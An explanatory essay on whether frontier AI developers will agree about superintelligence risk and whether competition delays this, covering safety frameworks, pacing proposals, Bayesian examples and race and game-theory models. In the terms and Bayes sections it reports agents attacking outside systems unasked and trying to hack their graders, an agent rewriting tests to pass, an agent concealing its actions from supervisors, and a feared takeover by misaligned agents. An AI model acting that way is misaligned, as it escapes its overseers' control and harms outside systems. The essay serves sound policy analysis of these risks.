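# Will frontier AI developers come to agree on the dangers of superintelligence, and does competition delay it?

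## What it would mean for AI developers to agree about safety

A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models. They compete hard for customers, researchers and computing power. The heads of most of them say the systems they are trying to build could do enormous harm. It is unclear whether the companies will come to agree about that danger and act on it, and whether competition delays this.

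Much of AI policy depends on whether developers will come to agree about the dangers of superintelligence. A company that believes it may lose control of its next model has a self-interested reason to hold the model back, since its staff and owners would suffer along with everyone else. If every developer comes to believe this in time, governments need only offer modest help, such as permission under competition law for rivals to coordinate. If some developers never believe it, or believe it but continue because a rival would otherwise take their place, safety depends on outside rules enforced through inspections and penalties.

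### The developers

The main frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta. People who left OpenAI founded several of its competitors. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left with a group of its researchers to start Anthropic in 2021 with AI safety as its focus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) recounts that he took part in the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then left and founded Safe Superintelligence. Google DeepMind has a separate origin, as Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and now chairs it within Google. These people have feuded for years, which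 is why Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, found it startling when four of them endorsed a slower pace on a single day.

The developers' businesses overlap more every year. Anthropic sells mostly to companies. OpenAI began with consumers, but its finance chief told investors in August 2026 that business customers now bring in more money than consumers do (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*). OpenAI also has 100,000 advertisers signed up for ChatGPT. Both companies have been cutting prices to win over software engineers. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue.

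Spending runs well ahead of income at Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had spending commitments of nearly $900 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counted at least $269 billion that it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing, so Google is both its rival and its supplier. Primack (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that investors have to cover the gap. In November Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) compared this with the previous high of $75 billion, which SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, had raised in June. A developer with commitments like these would still owe the money if it slowed down.

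### The terms of the argument

Superintelligence means a single AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, from mathematics to trial law. Some people building AI think it is near. In a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier companies, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao wrote that the laboratories were "very close" to AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

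Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a misaligned agent told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program. The best-known failure is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents attacked outside systems without being asked to. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents also tried to hack the software grading them.

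Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, with less and less human work, as when a model designs and runs the training experiments for its successor. Amodei puts the start of this across the industry at roughly the summer of 2026. The point at which it would become alarming is hard to define. Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at AI that doubles the rate of progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. Readers pointed out that the wording could also mean AI that doubles the productivity of researchers. That threshold would be much lower, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. Anthropic settled on the first meaning in April 2026.

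Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. For example, a developer might delay its next training run until outsiders have examined its last model. Amodei proposes checking that companies keep to such a plan by using embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and training process. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

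The remaining terms describe policy documents, where developers make most of their promises. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One of the earliest was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP, 2023), which had gone through eight versions by May 2026. These frameworks often contain if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. In early 2026, for example, the RSP included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which concerned the ability to automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

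A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Opus 4.6 had not, but conceded that this judgement was more subjective than it would like. An if-then commitment is only as firm as the procedure for deciding whether its condition has been met, and in this case the company that made the commitment also made that decision.

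### Four levels of convergence

"The developers agree" can mean several things, and the weakest of them is the easiest to achieve. It helps to separate four levels of convergence:

1. Developers agree that a serious danger exists.
2. They agree on what the danger is.
3. They follow similar safety practice.
4. Limits bind every developer.

In a hypothetical case, the chief executives of two companies, Halden and Tarn, both sign a one-sentence warning that superintelligence could be catastrophic. They have reached the first level of agreement without giving anything up. But Halden's researchers fear a model that secretly pursues its own goals, while Tarn's fear terrorists using a perfectly obedient one. Halden therefore spends its safety budget on detecting deception and Tarn on filters that block questions about pathogens, and each suspects the other of wasting money.

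Then an accident persuades Tarn that Halden was right, and the two agree on the danger but still differ in practice. Halden tests every model before its own staff may use it, while Tarn tests only before public release, so an untested model may run on Tarn's own network for months. Even if Tarn copies Halden's exact testing schedule, each company's framework still contains a competitor clause, which makes its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. If a third company releases a stronger model without testing it, Halden and Tarn can both drop their tests without breaking a promise. The fourth level requires a limit that also holds for the third company, and someone able to check compliance.

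Developers need not reach these levels in order. A law can bind a company that thinks it pointless, just as carmakers had to fit seat belts whether or not they agreed with the rule. Safety practices can also spread without shared belief. One way this might happen is what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which good safety practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts its safety effort because its rivals might.

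*Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees had signed, shows the gap between the first level and the second. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, commented on AI agents that find and exploit flaws in software. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google was concerned about a race that lacks assurances about governance and the public interest. A person can hold all three worries, but they call for different safeguards. On the fourth level, the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress."

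The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 kept the United States to self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It did not set the missing limits. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

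### Agreement and timing

Discussions often conflate whether AI developers will agree about the dangers of superintelligence with whether they will agree before it is built. Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once AI began to feel powerful. Even if he is right, that change could come too late, because AI may not feel powerful until a dangerous system exists.

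Safeguards will be ready in time only if the interval between the first clear warning and the dangerous system is longer than the time developers take to believe the warning plus the time they need to build the safeguards. If the interval is three years, belief takes one year and building takes eighteen months, the safeguards are ready with six months to spare. If recursive self-improvement cuts the interval to eighteen months and nothing else changes, they are ready a year late. Competition can make developers slower to believe the warning, take people and computing power away from safety work, and bring the dangerous system forward. Pacing is an attempt to lengthen the interval.

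How much time developers think is left depends partly on which danger they have in mind, so disagreement about the danger leads to disagreement about deadlines. Sutskever forecast that an AI that learns as well as a human, and then becomes superhuman, was five to twenty years away. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. These forecasts concern different systems, so both could turn out correct.

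Agreement might also come too early to be of much use. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of that time. He likens it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He has a point, since researchers could not have studied deception in models incapable of it. But the view is also convenient for the head of a company whose revenue, by Forlini's figures, grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. A slowdown in 2023 could still have given people time to set up inspection bodies and pass laws, which takes years.

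### From the first promises to December 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its RSP.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise, at an AI summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
- November 2025: Sutskever predicts to Patel that rival developers' alignment strategies will converge.
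- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites the RSP as version 3.0.
- July 2026: Employees of frontier companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- August 2026: METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, publishes its investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all back a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported.
- Late September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI sign the White House accord.
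- December 2026: The White House publishes the first deadlines under the accord, as Stan reported.

Observers read this record in three ways. Some, including Sutskever, expect rival developers to agree on how hard it is to build safe superintelligence, because increasingly powerful systems will make the evidence plain to all of them. Others expect commercial rivalry to delay that recognition or stop anyone from acting on it. A third group doubts that the developers' shared alarm comes from recognizing a real difficulty, and suspects either an honest mistake or what David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, called a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage.

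## The case that rivals will come to see the same dangers

Sutskever's forecast that AI companies will become more paranoid is one step in a longer argument he made to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He has a stake in the matter because his company, Safe Superintelligence, competes with the developers whose behaviour he predicts. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Amodei also expects rivals to grow more alike, but through a mechanism that works even if they never agree about the danger.

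### Sutskever's argument

The argument starts with Sutskever's view that most people who work on AI struggle to imagine powerful AI, because it would be so unlike the models they use every day. He told Patel that talking about it before it exists is like talking about being old and frail. People can try to picture it, but then they return to a life in which they are neither. The models available in 2025 also gave them some reason to feel unthreatened. Sutskever described a programmer asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that out, it brings back the first.

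Comments on *Pacing the Frontier* are consistent with this part of the argument. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, called the recent pace of progress a shock. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, said she was surprised every few months, however often she revised her predictions. People who sign a statement about slowing down are probably more inclined than their colleagues to report surprise, but these researchers have far better information than the public and still underestimated how fast AI would progress.

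Sutskever expects every AI company to change its approach to safety once AI makes few enough mistakes to feel powerful to the people building it. Their daily experience with the models would persuade them, so nobody would have to win an argument. He called this a prediction and added, "We'll see if I'm right."

In *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, a TED talk recorded in October 2023, Sutskever argued that worried companies would then start to cooperate "out of their own self-interest". If a company fears that any developer's AI could escape control, it benefits from helping its rivals prevent that, even if it cares nothing for them. He expected competitors to share technical information about safety. He also cited a pledge that OpenAI had kept on its website for five years, to help another company instead of competing with it if that company was far ahead and very close to human-level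 AI. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had done a round of joint safety testing, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* described as rare and Sutskever called a first small step.

He saw another sign in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to back down in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI took a similar position. In a post reproduced in techyes.pages.dev's *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*, he wrote that harder situations of this kind would come and that fierce competitors would have to put their differences aside. But the following month, a Fortune (2026) reporter asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could expect when the two companies' leaders so plainly could not get along.

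Sutskever also thinks governments and the public will want to act as AI becomes more visibly powerful, though he did not tell Patel what they would do. He was more specific in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, which he signed in July 2026, writing that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. So he does not expect companies to manage the problem by themselves.

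The last step is that alignment strategies converge. Patel asked why he expected all the companies to converge once someone found the right approach. Sutskever replied that their technical methods would probably converge eventually, but that he had meant convergence on what developers should be trying to build. He expects them to find some way of talking to one another. He also expects each to want its first superintelligent AI to be aligned and to care for sentient life, or to care for people, or to be democratic, or some combination of these.

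Two developers could follow this strategy and still build AIs with quite different loyalties. Sutskever favours building AI that cares about all sentient life. He reasons that the AI will be sentient too, and that people feel empathy because they understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so the criterion might do little to keep humans in control. Sutskever conceded that this might not be the best criterion and suggested putting it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider.

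He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems but did not know how to impose one. A year later, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were asking laboratories to agree on such limits, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Convergence matters so much to Sutskever because he expects several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time. He thinks things could go well, at least for quite a while, if the first several care for sentient life. This condition is demanding because if five developers reach superintelligence within a few months of one another and only four have adopted the shared strategy, the world still has to live with the fifth system.

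### Showing AI to the world

Sutskever concludes that if people cannot imagine powerful AI, developers have to show it to them. Safe Superintelligence had planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, without selling products along the way, to stay out of what he calls the rat race. By November 2025 he had changed his mind and put more weight on releasing AI in stages. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do cannot compare with watching an AI do it. As another reason, Patel said that engineers made aircraft and the Linux operating system safer largely by correcting failures that appeared in use. Sutskever said that his change of mind "may" affect his company's plans, and that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release.

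Demonstrating AI publicly has a drawback that he described elsewhere in the interview. When a company releases a breakthrough, its rivals won't see how it works, but they will learn that something new is possible and try to reproduce it. So a demonstration that alarms a rival's researchers also gives them something to copy. It also draws the company back into commercial competition, where it has to keep customers and prepare its next release.

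Sutskever's argument also assumes that companies will have plenty of time. He expected the methods of 2025 to keep improving for a while and then "peter out", and he forecast superhuman AI in five to twenty years, between 2030 and 2045. On that schedule, companies could become worried, start talking, bring in governments and settle on a strategy over several years. If recursive self-improvement has already begun, as Amodei believes, they may have to do all of this in months, and nothing in Sutskever's argument implies that they would be that quick.

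### The race to the top

Amodei's mechanism, the race to the top, can start without any new evidence about alignment because it relies on rivals feeling pressure to copy good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) takes care to distinguish it from an attempt to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

The pressure Amodei describes in most detail comes from hiring. Anthropic becomes known for some practice, X, and a candidate with several offers joins because of it. Amodei then asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody directs it, and thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

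A rival can respond to this pressure without believing that superintelligence is dangerous. Suppose Tarn and Halden, the hypothetical companies from the previous section, are competing for researchers. Six of the ten Tarn most wants choose Halden, and all six mention that Halden lets its safety staff publish their findings. Tarn may copy the policy just to fill its vacancies.

But pressure from recruits should spread cheap, visible practices more easily than the long delays that pacing depends on. In the same example, letting people publish costs little, but holding back a finished model for three months might cost Tarn a large part of its annual sales, and six researchers are unlikely to be worth that much.

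It is hard to tell how well the mechanism has worked so far. Amodei has seen it at first hand, having recruited thousands of people, but he does not say what X was or which rivals responded. CA23 (2026), a generally hostile essay in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But *Two Anthropics* notes that rivals facing the same regulatory pressure might have written similar safety frameworks anyway. Telling the two explanations apart would require finding a practice that rivals adopted after Anthropic did and that no government was asking for.

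Amodei says the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, which has more influence over other companies' standards. He admits that this creates "a real tension", because being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote he adds that a company that is behind can still raise others' standards, though less powerfully.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, bases his objection on those admissions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which leads its rivals to run both races. Since a company can set an example from second place, being first has to add enough influence to justify the extra speed. Mowshowitz thinks it does not, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practice "woefully inadequate". A smaller worry of his is that candidates who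 want to fit in at Anthropic may praise X for that reason and give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much it matters, although he thinks the effects are usually good.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh does not accuse anyone of bad faith. People who sincerely think their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that makes each compromise easier to justify. This is one person's account, but it shows how the tension Amodei admits could keep being settled in favour of speed. Amodei disagrees and says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or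 large parts of its lead for its mission.

Whether the trade is good depends largely on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks alignment mainly requires operational excellence and people who care about safety. If that view is right, the whole industry benefits from copying Anthropic, and some acceleration may be tolerable. If alignment is much harder, rivals will be copying practices that don't work and will reach dangerous systems sooner.

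Even on the kinder view, a company can do more than set an example. In the post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares criticizes leaders who say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He argues that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances. Amodei now asks for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which suggests he no longer expects the race to the top to be enough.

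### Two developers and the same evidence

We can test Sutskever's claim that increasingly powerful AI will make the right strategy clear to everyone with some arithmetic. Suppose that, before any accident has happened, Tarn thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is very hard, and Halden thinks there is a 60% chance. Then an AI agent at a third company conceals what it is doing from its supervisors, and the company publishes everything about the incident. Tarn and Halden both judge that such an incident is five times as likely if alignment is very hard than if it is not.

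Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the statement is true

Tarn's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by five gives 5 to 9, or 5 chances in 14, which is 36%. Halden's 60% is odds of 3 to 2, which become 15 to 2, or 88%. A second, unrelated incident of equal weight multiplies the odds by five again.

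| Incidents so far | Tarn | Halden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% |
| One | 36% | 88% |
| Two | 74% | 97% |
| Three | 93% | 99.5% |

The first incident slightly widens the gap between the two companies, from 50 percentage points to a little over 52. Tarn's managers more than triple their estimate but still think alignment is probably manageable. The second incident cuts the gap to about 24 points and the third to about 6. Sutskever's expectation therefore holds in the long run, but a single warning, however well publicized, does not bring the companies into agreement.

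Action may lag further. Suppose each company will accept a slowdown once it thinks alignment is more likely than not to be very hard. Halden would accept one before anything has gone wrong, while Tarn would accept one only after the second incident. If serious incidents come a year apart, Halden has to wait up to two years for its rival, and the world has to get through two incidents without a catastrophe.

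The rule applies equally to reassuring evidence. If a test gave a result that was five times as likely if alignment is not very hard than if it is, Halden's estimate would drop from 60% to 23%. If alignment turns out to be easy, rivals who share their evidence should all end up relaxed about it.

### How the mechanism breaks

The table assumes that both companies see the evidence, find it informative and agree on what it means. Each assumption can fail.

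Suppose first that the incident happens inside Halden, which keeps it secret to protect its reputation. Halden moves to 88% and Tarn stays at 10%. Tarn may then see Halden's sudden caution as timidity or as an opportunity. Such secrecy is normal for a company like Sutskever's, as his own interview shows. He believes that alignment may be difficult partly because what models learn in training does not carry over reliably to new situations. When Patel asked how to fix this, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. So although he predicts that competitors will share safety information, he was withholding ideas that might bear on safety.

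Public evidence can also be weak. If an agent deletes a file it should have kept, the cause could be a hidden goal or a badly written instruction. Suppose alignment being very hard makes such an event only 1.2 times as likely. Tarn's estimate of the probability that alignment is very hard then rises from 10% to 12%, and Halden's from 60% to 64%. It takes about nine such events to shift their estimates as much as one of the clear incidents in the table, so misbehaviour could become common without settling the disagreement.

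The worst case is disagreement about what an incident shows. If the company where the agent misbehaved publishes a full account and repairs the fault within a week, Halden's researchers might concentrate on the deception and move to 88%. Tarn's might concentrate on the quick repair, judge that such an episode is twice as likely if alignment is manageable as if it isn't, and go from 10% to 5%. A second such episode would take Halden to 97% and Tarn below 3%. The two companies would move further apart with each episode, even though they have the same facts and both reason consistently.

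People who take the danger seriously already disagree about what the success of today's safeguards shows. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with current AI systems, apart from the economic and social ones. A reader who thinks careful engineering will also be enough for superintelligence will find that success encouraging. Mowshowitz considers it weak evidence about later systems because he expects the problem to change as they become more capable. Further success with today's models will not settle this disagreement unless the two sides first agree on which results from weaker systems are evidence about stronger ones.

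### What would prove the position wrong

Sutskever said convergence would come "at some point", which makes his forecast hard to refute. As long as rivals disagree, a defender can say that AI does not feel powerful yet. But people inside the companies have begun to say that it does. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, described AI performing superhuman feats of software engineering and making breakthroughs at the frontier of mathematics. If AI now feels that powerful to its builders, the predicted change in their behaviour should already be visible.

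The change should be most visible at the companies that used to worry least. In the table, Tarn's estimate rises by 64 points over two incidents and Halden's by only 37, because Halden's started higher. If developers that began as sceptics go through several serious and well-documented incidents without changing their testing, their release dates or the resources they give to safety, either they are not learning from the evidence or something is stopping them from acting on it. Sutskever would also be wrong if companies grew more worried but kept useful safety techniques to themselves, because he expects worried companies to share them. Developers' goals for their most advanced systems should also become more alike as those systems improve. If one company sought an AI that cares for all sentient life while another wanted strict obedience to its owner, and neither changed its goal as the evidence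 came in, the central prediction would have failed.

If Amodei's mechanism works, rivals should copy some practices that take substantial money or time, without being legally required to. If they copy only the practices that take little of either, the race to the top is real but too weak to slow anyone down. Practices should also spread faster when Anthropic is ahead than when it is behind. If rivals copy Anthropic just as readily when it is behind, it could keep its influence without holding the lead, and Mowshowitz would be right that the extra speed achieved nothing.

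## The case that competition delays recognition or makes it useless

Sutskever and Amodei both expect rivals to improve one another, through shared evidence or through the race to the top. Others argue that rivalry leads people at the companies to underestimate the danger, so they recognize it late. A separate argument is that people at the companies may understand the danger well and carry on anyway, because a company that slows down alone loses its place to a competitor. Better evidence might correct a mistaken belief, but it would do little to change the behavior of people who are already frightened and think their company can't stop without falling behind.

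### How rivalry could distort belief

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence partly by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. This is easiest when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about AI safety often is. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that even people who understand a neural network's technical details may struggle to measure how safe it is. An overconfident company can therefore spend too little on safety without meaning to.

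A modest bias could cause a long delay. In the previous section's example, two incidents raised Tarn's estimate that alignment is very hard from 10% to more than 50%. Suppose Tarn's managers have a product launch at stake and persuade themselves that each incident is only twice as likely if alignment is very hard as it would be otherwise, instead of five times. The first incident then raises their estimate to 18% instead of 36%, and they need four incidents to pass 50%. At one incident a year, their wishful thinking delays recognition by two years.

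Selection can have a similar effect even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%, an average of 27.5%. If everyone above 25% refuses to build frontier models, the estimates of the five who take the jobs average 15%. Founders are selected in the same way, and worried employees can leave, as Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024.

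Rivalry can also distort beliefs about the rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could sustain an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and his disclosure set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*).

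Pressure from investors may also distort how developers judge the danger. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep producing better models to justify their valuations, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years. But this pressure better explains why a company would keep going than why its researchers would stop thinking the work is dangerous.

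Nobody seems to have measured motivated reasoning inside the frontier developers, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Alexander concludes that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. If competition had kept people at the companies from seeing the danger, they should be noticeably less worried than outsiders.

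Kokotajlo, who gives talks to current employees, told Mills that the companies have a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether they should stop. People in denial about the dangers would not keep asking whether to stop. Competition has not prevented recognition, though it may have made it slower or shallower.

### The race model

There is more evidence that competition keeps developers from acting on the dangers they recognize than that it delays recognition. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him less than a week after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The company had paused some frontier development after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident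 but still released the model, which observers called a generational leap.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how sensible people could end up in this position. Their model has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and *µ*.
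- *µ* measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking.
- *s* is a team's safety effort, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions (a higher *s*) lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

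Suppose Tarn and its rival Halden know each other's capabilities. Halden's capability is 0.8, Tarn's is 0.5, and the enmity between them is 0.5. If Halden chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is zero, and Tarn can win with any safety level below 0.5. Winning with a level just below 0.5 is worth almost 0.5 to Tarn. Letting Halden win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so Tarn cuts its precautions and overtakes Halden.

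Halden therefore has to lower its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. That happens at 0.6. Tarn would then have to drop to 0.3 to draw level, which is worth 0.3, and letting Halden win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3. In general:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (with a maximum of 1)

In this example the chance of disaster is 40%. If Halden's lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. Halden can take every precaution only if its lead is at least 0.5.

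The overall risk is the average risk across all the capabilities the teams might have. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with *µ* = 1 except in the last row.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
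| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more than risk-taking. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win in a larger field.

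Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has to decide based on average odds. If it reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the reduction also adds risk in the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*). A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a specific reason to cut precautions.

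This model produces a 67% risk even though every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. The result depends on the strong assumptions that precautions always slow teams down, that the race has a finish line, and that teams choose only once and cannot bargain. Askell and colleagues caution that companies arriving second often do better, because they can learn from the leader, and that the AI race may have no finish line.

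The assumption about enmity matters most. An enmity of 1 describes a chief executive who considers a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, including their own family, should have an enmity much closer to 0. With two fully informed teams, *µ* = 1 and an enmity of 0.1, the risk is about 10%, which is still alarming but far below 67%.

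### Two games that look alike

Whether a shared view of the danger would slow anyone down depends on what a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. The payoffs in the tables below are invented, with Halden's listed first and higher numbers better.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Tarn slows | Tarn races |
|---|---|---|
| Halden slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Halden races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Tarn slows, Halden gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Tarn races, Halden gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Halden therefore races even if it trusts Tarn to slow, and Tarn reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed.

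Now suppose both companies come to believe that racing ahead alone has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing. The expected payoff of doing so then falls from 4 to 2.

**Assurance game (stag hunt)**

| | Tarn slows | Tarn races |
|---|---|---|
| Halden slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Halden races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, Halden does best by doing whatever Tarn does. Rivals who agree on the danger will both slow down if they trust each other, but will both race if they don't, even though each knows that racing is worse.

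Askell and colleagues give a rule for how much a developer must trust its rival before it will slow down. Let *p* be the probability Halden gives to Tarn slowing. In the assurance game, slowing is worth 3*p* to Halden and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so Halden slows if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing is still worth 3*p* but racing is worth 3*p* + 1, so Halden races whatever the value of *p*.

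They list five things that favour cooperation. One is trust itself, and the other four correspond to cells of the table:

- Shared upside is a larger gain when both slow.
- Low exposure is a smaller loss for a company that slows alone.
- Low advantage is a smaller gain for a company that races alone.
- Shared downside is a worse result when both race.

Lowering the advantage of racing alone turned the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. A worse outcome from racing together can then reduce the trust required. If the companies decide that racing together is also twice as dangerous as they had thought, so that it is worth 0.5 each, slowing is worthwhile for Halden with only a one-in-three chance that Tarn will slow too. But both companies must see the danger. If Tarn still sees the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, it will race regardless, and Halden, knowing this, will race too, even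 if it is convinced of the danger itself.

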